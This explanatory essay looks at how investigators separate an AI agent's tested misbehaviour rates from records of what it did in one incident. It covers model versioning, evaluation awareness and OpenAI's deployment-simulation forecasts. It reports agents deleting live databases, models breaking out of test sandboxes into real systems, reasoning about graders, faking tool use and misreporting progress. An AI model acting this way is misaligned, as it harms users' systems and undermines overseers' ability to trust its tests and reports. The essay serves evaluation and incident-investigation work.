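# Test Results and Records as Evidence of What an AI System Did

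## What a system tends to do and what it did

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release, partly to estimate how often they will misbehave. Test results cannot show what a system did on a particular occasion. When something goes wrong, investigators work that out mainly from records, such as the commands the system sent and the changes that other computers registered. They borrow from software testing, computer forensics and the study of accidents in fields like aviation.

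An invented dispute shows how people confuse what a system tends to do with what it did. A small online retailer uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software, to tidy up its order system. The agent starts at 13:40 on a Tuesday, and at 14:02 the retailer's customer database disappears. The agent had a password that let it delete the database, but so did two engineers and a scheduled clean-up script. The retailer blames the agent. The vendor answers that the model inside the agent passed its safety tests, in which it almost never deleted data without permission.

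Real companies have reported losses of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, said an agent from the software platform Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when the running system was not supposed to change. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives an account from Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS. He said that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Both accounts come from customers, and in both cases the agent afterwards produced something like a confession.

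### A rate and an event

"This model rarely deletes data" means that the model deletes something it shouldn't in only a small share of its uses. That is a claim about a rate, while "This agent deleted the database at 14:02" is a claim about a single event that specifies when and where it happened and which agent did it.

To estimate how often a model makes wrongful deletions, testers have to decide what counts as one, run the model many times, and divide the number of wrongful deletions by the number of runs. One run provides almost no evidence of the rate, but a thousand provide a good deal if they resemble the uses that people care about.

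Counting test results is nearly useless for establishing how the deletion happened. The relevant evidence is the exact command the agent sent, the account the database server recorded for the deletion, whether the clocks on the two machines agreed, and whether the clean-up script ran that afternoon. The vendor could run another ten thousand tests without learning which of the four password holders issued the command.

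Both claims can be true. A model that rarely deletes data may still have done so that Tuesday. One proven deletion would contradict the vendor only if the vendor had said "never". It would also barely change a low estimated rate if the model had done the same sort of work without trouble for very many other customers. Likewise, a bad test score would do little to support the retailer's claim. A model that deletes data in half of its tests could still have been doing something harmless at 14:02 while the script deleted the retailer's data.

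The vendor's answer is still relevant. If the records are gone, a low rate is some reason to look harder at the script and the engineers, though how strong a reason depends on how rarely they delete databases too. An available server log would be much better evidence.

### What a test measures

In an evaluation, or test, testers run a model or system on chosen inputs to estimate what it can do or tends to do. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, breaks a test into parts. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader, which may be code, another AI model or a person, scores the attempt.

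To test whether an agent deletes data it shouldn't, testers might build a copy of a company's system and fill it with fake customer records, along with some old files that are safe to delete. They ask the agent to free up disk space. When it finishes, a grader checks whether the customer records are still there. The testers then restore the copy and repeat the test.

Tests are repeated because a model's outputs vary between runs. A model may succeed at one task 90% of the time and at another 50% of the time, and a pass today does not guarantee a pass tomorrow. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row, assuming the trials are independent. "The model passed its safety tests" therefore means that the model passed some proportion of its trials and somebody decided that the proportion was good enough.

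Testers want the proportion to carry over to ordinary use. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, as a sandbox meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice. They also warn that a bare pass or fail leaves out a lot of information. An agent that fails a coding task through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project's code. A vendor could therefore quote an honest overall score that omits the one behaviour the retailer cares about.

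### How an agent acts, and what it leaves behind

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. The software around the model, called scaffolding, builds the model's inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes tools as what agents use to act in the real world, and its examples include a bank account.

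In the retailer's case, the scaffolding would give the model the vendor's standing instructions, the retailer's request and a list of available tools. Before answering or acting, the model would write some reasoning text (often called a chain of thought). It would then request a tool, perhaps with a command that lists the tables in the database. The scaffolding would run the command and add the result to the model's next input, and the model would write again. Kirgis and colleagues describe this loop as continuing until the agent judges that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Some runs take a few tool calls and others take thousands of steps. If the retailer is right, one of the calls between 13:40 and 14:02 contained a command to delete the database.

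The vendor tested a model, but the retailer's loss involved a model plus its scaffolding, a password that granted wide permissions, and whatever the retailer typed that afternoon. Anthropic makes the same point about testing when it says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffolding and the model working together.

An agent's misbehaviour is harder to investigate than a chatbot's. An incident with a simpler AI system may consist of one input and one output. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an agent incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and exchanges with its surroundings. Agents also combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

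Two kinds of record preserve the sequence. A transcript is the stored sequence of one run's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. An activity log also covers the rest of the system, with time-stamped records of the inputs and outputs of every component, such as the model, the filters that screen inputs, and the code that turns the model's text into commands. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log each component so that an investigator can tell how it contributed to the incident. In the retailer's case, suppose the transcript contains a request from the model to delete a temporary copy of the database, and the scaffolding's log shows that a fault there sent the command to the live database. A reader with only the transcript would miss the fault and might well conclude that the agent never touched the customer data.

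Neither record is the same as the state of the database. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked the flight, but it has done so only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, an agent's message that it has deleted customer data is good evidence that the model produced the message. To confirm the deletion, an investigator would check an effect record, which is the affected system's own record of its changes. The confessions in the Replit and PocketOS stories are also messages from agents, so somebody still has to check them.

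### Incidents, deployment and tests with real effects

An incident is a particular event in which an AI system's actions caused harm or may have done so. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a stricter definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt. It requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard". The looser definition suits the start of an investigation, because on Tuesday afternoon nobody at the retailer knows yet whether the agent had anything to do with the loss, but they still need to start keeping records.

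Deployment here means any use of a system in which its actions can have real effects, including use inside the company that built it. The usual business meaning, releasing a product to customers, is too narrow for an investigator because an agent that deletes a database does the same damage whether it runs at a customer's office or inside that company.

Statutes may define deployment more narrowly. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most heavily trained AI models, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, and doing so mainly for development or evaluation does not count (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA). The law still requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and its incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Someone who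 reads that a model "was not deployed" at the time of an incident should find out which meaning the writer intended.

Tests make this distinction even less clear. Testers usually try to isolate an agent from real systems by using fake companies and fake data, but sometimes the isolation fails. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models in hacking exercises broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

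A test can also affect the outside world without a containment fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. All these runs were meant as tests but had real effects, as a deployment would. Their transcripts can be used to count how often models overstep, and they are also evidence of what happened to particular victims.

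### Who has to keep the two apart

Incident responders reach the retailer first, and their job is to stop the damage and restore service. They have to decide within minutes whether to disable the agent's password. A reassuring test score is a bad reason to leave it active, and they can disable it without concluding that the agent was at fault.

Forensic examiners come later and work to a different standard, because their findings may end up in a legal dispute. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between two aims an incident report might serve, reproducing the incident and supplying verifiable evidence for legal proceedings. Reproduction is closer to testing. If the vendor starts the agent again with the same instructions and it deletes a copy of the database, that proves the agent can do so, but not that it did so on Tuesday. Since outputs vary, a second run that leaves the data alone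 would not rule out that the agent deleted the original.

Outside evaluators used to measure mostly rates of behaviour, but some now also investigate particular events. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to form their own view of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigators to ask which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active, all of which they can answer from records. METR also wants them to ask whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances. That question is about a tendency, so they can't answer it from the logs of a single incident.

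Outsiders also often lack the records. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers hold the reasoning text and the system details, while public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. In the retailer's dispute, the vendor may well hold the transcript. If it could produce the transcript but offers a test score instead, it hasn't answered the question about what happened at 14:02.

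Regulators ask for both kinds of information, usually in different documents. Under SB 53, a large developer publishes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. A report of a critical safety incident gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened. The retailer's lost database would fall far below the law's threshold for such a report. One of the law's incident categories also separates tests from events. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can trigger a report if this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

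Courts faced a version of this problem with people long before it arose with AI models. *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015), in the US Federal Rules of Evidence, bars a party from using evidence of someone's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion, with some exceptions, including one for criminal defendants. For example, a driver's reputation for carelessness generally can't be used to prove that the driver ran a particular red light. But *Rule 406. Habit; Routine Practice* lets a court admit evidence of a person's habit, or an organisation's routine practice, for that purpose.

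The vendor's lawyers would presumably want a test result to count as something like a habit, since it records what the model did repeatedly in a defined situation. The retailer's lawyers could reply that the model is neither a person nor an organisation, and that its habit was to leave fake data alone in a test. The wording of the two rules does not settle the argument, because neither mentions machines. Even if a court admits a habit, it is only evidence, and the other side can still show the judge the server log.

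## Check whether the test covered the system and conditions of the incident

The vendor's test result is evidence about the retailer's loss only to the extent that the vendor tested what the retailer was running. An investigator can check this by going through the possible differences in order, from the model itself to whether the model could detect that it was being tested. A difference doesn't make the test result wrong, but anyone who relies on the result needs a better reason to think the difference didn't matter than "it's basically the same system".

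### Model version

The investigator needs the exact name of the version that the vendor tested and of the version that the agent's software requested on Tuesday. The check fails if the names differ, or if either is a family name like "GPT-5" or an alias, which is a fixed name that the provider can redirect to newer models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a customer could have used all ten without changing any code.

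Even a thorough test report may not show whether the tests covered the system involved in an incident. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the report on tests and risks published with the model, is forty pages long and gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers' software can request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to show which dated version OpenAI had tested. Of the nine developers they examined, Anthropic came closest to identifying what it had tested, because it names a fixed version and states that it tested the final release of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

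*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports an audit of public documentation from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None met the full standard, which required the documentation to identify the tested version, let customers see which version was answering them, and explain when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows the old safety claims.

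The same researchers ran four small probes of live systems. One examined safety responses that redirect the user instead of refusing, one compared endpoints (the addresses where software reaches a model) serving DeepSeek V3, one compared languages within a single deployment, and one repeated deterministic queries for 30 days. Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. The researchers couldn't clearly attribute these variations to a cause because nothing public ties the running systems to a particular tested version. Their audit covers only public documents. A provider may hold private records that show which tested version was running, and an investigator should ask for them.

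Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a claim like "this model passed" asserts both that some configuration behaved well when testers ran it and that people who use the same name later will reach the same configuration. A configuration includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), prompts, filters, serving software and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable over a period, region or group of users if it refers to the same configuration throughout. Without that stability, the claim is "unbound". It may be true of whatever the testers ran, but nobody can use the name to find out which configuration that was.

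To see how stable real model names are, they sent OpenAI's service the same prompt repeatedly between March and May 2026, keeping every setting they controlled the same. They collected 11,600 responses for each of six model names, four of them dated. Each response came with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind it. Each dated name returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses.

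This is weaker evidence of changing behaviour than it looks, because OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and a new one might mean only different hardware. But it does mean the fingerprint can't prove that Tuesday's agent ran the configuration the vendor tested. A better identifier is a hash, a code computed from a deployment's contents. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with one, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that a tester who notes the hash can later confirm that a deployment is identical bit for bit.

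If no such identifier exists, an investigator can check the provider's documents next. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which argues that audit evidence can expire, searches such documents for changes in how a provider serves the same model, a different model returned under the same name, and default settings that differ between platforms.

A vendor who admits to an update may argue that it was too small to matter, but needs new tests to support that argument. Earlier research found that apparently well-behaved models can lose safety features after fine-tuning, a round of further training. Building on those findings, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) argues from theory and experiment that tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned (roughly, keep behaving as its developers intend) after an update.

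Systems that keep learning during use would make this problem worse, because their weights change as they work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. Users push back, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request, and over thousands of exchanges it refuses less and less. The original test of its refusals no longer describes it, even though nobody has attacked it or released a new version. According to the article, this kind of learning was still some way off for leading models in January 2026. An agent that only keeps notes and rereads them is different, because its weights stay the same and an investigator can read the notes.

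### System prompt and scaffolding

The system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before any request. This check fails if the tested prompt differs from the one used on Tuesday, or if nobody can produce both. The same applies to the scaffolding. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that alignment testing has largely become scoring a model's outputs on fixed inputs. Such a test may leave out the vendor's scaffolding.

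Small differences can have measurable effects. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tests the effect of changing only the date in the system prompt. Among prompts that got a final answer on both dates, the outcome changed for an average of 1.5% with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and 7.1% with the small open model SmolLM3. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, which the paper measures separately. Changes to scaffolding can have larger effects. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which better scaffolding raised leading models' scores on a software-repair benchmark by as much as 20%. That analysis measured skill, so it doesn't show whether the same change would make an agent more or less careful with a database.

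### Tools, permissions and safeguards

Suppose the vendor's test agent could read tables and move files but had no password that let it delete a database. It could not have deleted one whatever the model tried, so its clean record would not be evidence that the model avoids deleting databases. A test fails the check on tools and permissions when the action under investigation needed a tool or permission that the test agent lacked.

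It can also fail when the test agent's tools were only simulated. Testers often simulate tool responses so that an unreleased model can't damage live systems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured how convincing such a simulation can be. One model invented tool responses for a coding agent, and a second model tried to tell the simulated run from a real one. With a basic simulator, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator was given the original conversation, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. An investigator can ask which of these aids the vendor's simulator had.

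Safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that can stop a run, and prompts that make a person approve risky commands. The test doesn't match the incident if a safeguard was on in one and off in the other. If the vendor tested with an approval prompt that the retailer had switched off, the deletion rate may be low because somebody kept clicking "no". A test without safeguards can instead overstate the risk in normal use. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra "without production safeguards" on two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100% on one and 42.4% on the other. Those scores measure what the model can do, not how often a customer whose requests go through OpenAI's filters would succeed.

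The host can change the safeguards too. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure applies default content filtering that OpenAI's own service lacks, so two customers can use the same GPT-5 model and get different behaviour.

### Inputs and length of run

Test inputs are often unlike ordinary requests because testers choose them to be difficult. Williams and colleagues describe the usual mix as synthetic or handwritten prompts, plus real ones that testers picked because they were hard, serious or adversarial. OpenAI adds in its summary of that work that people generally build such tests with particular misbehaviours in mind. These tests are good for finding rare failures, but they may not cover an ordinary request that nobody thought to include, such as "tidy up the order system". The test did not cover the incident if no task resembled that request, or if the retailer's database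 had an awkward feature that the fake one lacked, such as live tables with names like "old_orders".

An agent has more chances to go wrong in a longer run. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive error at each step, independently of the other steps, it would make at least one such error in about 0.2% of 20-step runs and 9.5% of 1,000-step runs. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent that misreads a table early on may act on the mistake for the rest of the run.

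Longer runs also give an agent more time to succeed at a hard task. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of text the agents could process, up to 50 million tokens (word fragments). A short test can therefore miss things an agent can do.

If the incident happened later in its run than the point where the test runs stopped, that is a sign that the test did not cover the incident's conditions. The retailer's agent had been working for 22 minutes when the database disappeared. Most of the experiments by Williams and colleagues regenerate only one response in a conversation. That seems to be enough for chat, since they saw no meaningful improvement in early trials with several turns, but they note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls.

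### Whether the model could tell it was in a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or reasons about, the fact that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves outside tests. The clearest warning sign is reasoning text in the test transcripts that mentions a test or a grader. Another is a test with many cues that reveal it as a test, such as exam-style questions.

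Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They compared traditional tests with production traffic, meaning real conversations with ChatGPT users.

| Measure | What it counts | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Runs that a separate GPT-5.2 call, asked to choose, labels as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Verbalised awareness | Runs where the model's reasoning text states that it is being evaluated | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
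| Metagaming | Runs where the model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detection figures show how different tests look from real use. The researchers gave the detector each complete run and prompted it to judge whether the run was a test or real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on production traffic seem to have involved users informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments. Because the detector is a separate call prompted to make this judgment, its success doesn't show that the model made the same judgment while it was working.

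Verbalised awareness is closer to that, since it comes from the model's own reasoning during the run. It was much rarer than detection even in the alignment tests, and the monitor found none in the capability tests. Perhaps the model usually didn't consider whether it was in a test, or it may have noticed without writing that down. A count of written statements can't distinguish between these explanations.

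Metagaming is the broadest measure of what a model writes. OpenAI uses the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Reasoning about how a grader will mark an answer counts as metagaming even if the reasoning never addresses whether the task is a safety test. OpenAI says metagaming is not harmful in itself.

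None of the three measures shows that GPT-5.2 behaved differently because it was in a test. The researchers also had monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and judge how far awareness of being tested had influenced its decisions. The monitors found an influence more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments, where a model continues real conversations. This suggests an effect, but it relies on the monitors' interpretation of what the model wrote. A direct experiment would run the same task with and without the giveaways and compare what the agent did. Without that experiment, signs of awareness in the vendor's tests are a reason to give the clean score less weight, but nobody can say how much less.

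Some tests avoid much of this problem. In the simulated deployments, which OpenAI also uses to forecast rates of misbehaviour, all three measures were within 2.6 times their production levels. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests use prompts from production traffic and so don't have this weakness.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's limitations to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. In one test, OpenAI hid a second, illegitimate answer in the test software for some very hard hacking problems. Astra never tried to take it, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so most of the time. But in at least half of its runs, Astra was reasoning about how it would be graded, so we can't tell from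 the score alone whether it had become more honest than Sol or better at spotting a trap.

### What the pass mark leaves out

Even when all the conditions match, a grader that inspects only the final state would give full marks to an agent that deleted the customer table, noticed, and restored it from a backup. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that had to follow a written policy while managing code repositories and online shops. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

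Kirgis and colleagues did a case study of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow the airline's rules. The score estimates how often an agent would get a task right five times out of five. They read the logs of 13 models and found that half of the 50 tasks were faulty, with answer keys that broke the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. When they removed those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

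They then took 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids, and used an AI judge to look for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are a small basis for that ratio, but an airline that chose between the two by score would not have known about a difference that could cost it money every day.

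An agent's test results can also look safe because it never got far enough to do damage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages included a statement like "The task can't be solved with the information provided". The institute also warns that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, though it doesn't count such cases.

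This affects how the retailer should read the vendor's score. Suppose the vendor ran 1,000 trials and found two wrongful deletions, a rate of 0.2%. If the agent refused or gave up in 600 of them before it touched any data, only the other 400 tested its care with data, and the rate among those is 0.5%. The investigator should ask for the transcripts, or at least for a count of the trials in which the agent got far enough that it could have done harm.

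### Two failures that testing missed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found it had become unusually sycophantic. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and reversed the change within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

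OpenAI reported that the update had done well in its pre-release tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the release, but the tests it used to make that decision included none specifically for sycophancy, the behaviour that went wrong. Comparing version numbers would not have revealed this gap, because OpenAI had tested the same model it released.

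In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in how it ran its models had intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, and disrupted the step that picks the next word.

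For weeks, Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic explained this partly by saying that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which would let it reach the right final answer and pass. The faults also affected only some servers, so a tester and a customer could have requested the same model in the same minute, with only the customer's request going to a faulty server. The retailer's investigator would therefore want to know which servers handled the agent's requests between 13:40 and 14:02, as well as which model the agent requested.

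## Compare predicted rates with recorded rates

In both of those cases, users noticed the problem before the developer's tests revealed it. A developer can check its tests more methodically by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, releasing it, and counting how often it does. The predicted rate is the share of uses in which the developer expects a behaviour, and the recorded rate is the share of actual uses in which a fixed measuring procedure detects it. OpenAI has compared the two for several GPT-5 models using deployment simulation, the method it also used in its evaluation-awareness study.

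### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off right after the chosen message.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
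4. For each known kind, a grader (an AI model with a fixed prompt) labels the responses. The share it flags becomes the forecast, and the researchers freeze both the forecast and the grader.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to look something up online. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer, let GPT-5.4 write its own, and have a grader judge whether GPT-5.4 invented any search results.

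They did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent and other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models, so nothing like the retailer's agent was in the sample.

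The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the recorded rates until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the GPT-5.4 forecasts to fit the results. The final forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release.

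### How close the forecasts came

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues used this test on disallowed content to compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of "challenging prompts" drawn from real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Where the recorded rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

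Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. Every model scored perfectly on the extremist-content prompts, so the scores predicted no change, but the recorded rate rose, fell by more than half, and then rose more than fivefold. The rate never exceeded 5 per 100,000 responses, so those swings may reflect only a few cases.

Before release, nobody knows which categories will change by a factor of 1.5, so a reader can't restrict the forecast to those. With the small changes included, the simulation's forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases, and those from the challenging prompts were right in 16.

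The forecasts also came fairly close to the actual rates. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and recorded rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is strong partly because rates differ so widely between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so a forecaster can do well on this measure just by knowing which behaviours are common. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

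It takes much less work to forecast that each rate will stay the same as last time. Overall, the simulation did not beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse on the measure the team chose in advance, which penalises a forecast more heavily when it gave the observed count a lower probability. An earlier calculation put the simulation slightly ahead, but it used a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Neither difference was statistically significant.

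The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Recorded for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Recorded for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
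| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful for categories whose rates changed substantially. It was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The best example is lying about tools, because anyone relying on the old rate would have missed its threefold rise.

### The calculator-hacking forecast

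Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say that their automated audit would have found it before that release. Forecasting how common it would be proved harder than detecting it. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and recorded 35.2, about 21 times as many. In a sample of 700,000 responses, those rates correspond to about 12 and about 246 cases. A forecast that repeated the previous recorded rate would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

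An error like this has two possible sources. The simulation may run the model differently from the real service, or users may have started sending the new model different requests. To separate the two, the researchers ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own users. That gives three rates to compare:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's users
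- S, from GPT-5.4 answering its own users in the simulation
- R, the rate recorded in the real service

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

F and S come from the same model in the same simulation, so F/S shows the effect of the change in traffic. S and R involve the same model and the same users, so S/R shows the effect of the unrealistic simulation. The two effects can cancel. If the change in traffic made F twice S, and the simulation made S half of R, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

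For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, which leaves at least a factor of 8 for the simulation. They suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real service, and say they have since fixed it. If they're right, later forecasts should have fewer errors this large, but only new comparisons with recorded rates can confirm that.

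A developer can also run part of this check before a release by simulating the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with that model's recorded rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison for GPT-5.4 and notes that it sometimes reveals significant biases in the estimates. The card also forecasts that GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in about 0.056% of responses without OpenAI's other safeguards. This forecast is comparable only with a rate recorded before those safeguards act.

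There is less evidence for agents like the retailer's. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay about 120,000 coding-agent runs by its employees. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs, its misbehaviour rates roughly matched the recorded ones. This suggests that the simulation is faithful, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model, whose users might give it different work.

### Rates that vary within one release

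The recorded rate can also change while the model keeps the same name. Williams and colleagues measured weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. The opposite was true for the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the researchers can't attribute the weekly variation to users alone.

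A recorded rate therefore needs dates. GPT-5.4's rates come from two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after its release. A customer who had a problem in May would need the rate for May, or a reason to think it hadn't changed since March.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside investigators usually can't get a developer's private conversations, but they can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to have their chats published with their names removed.

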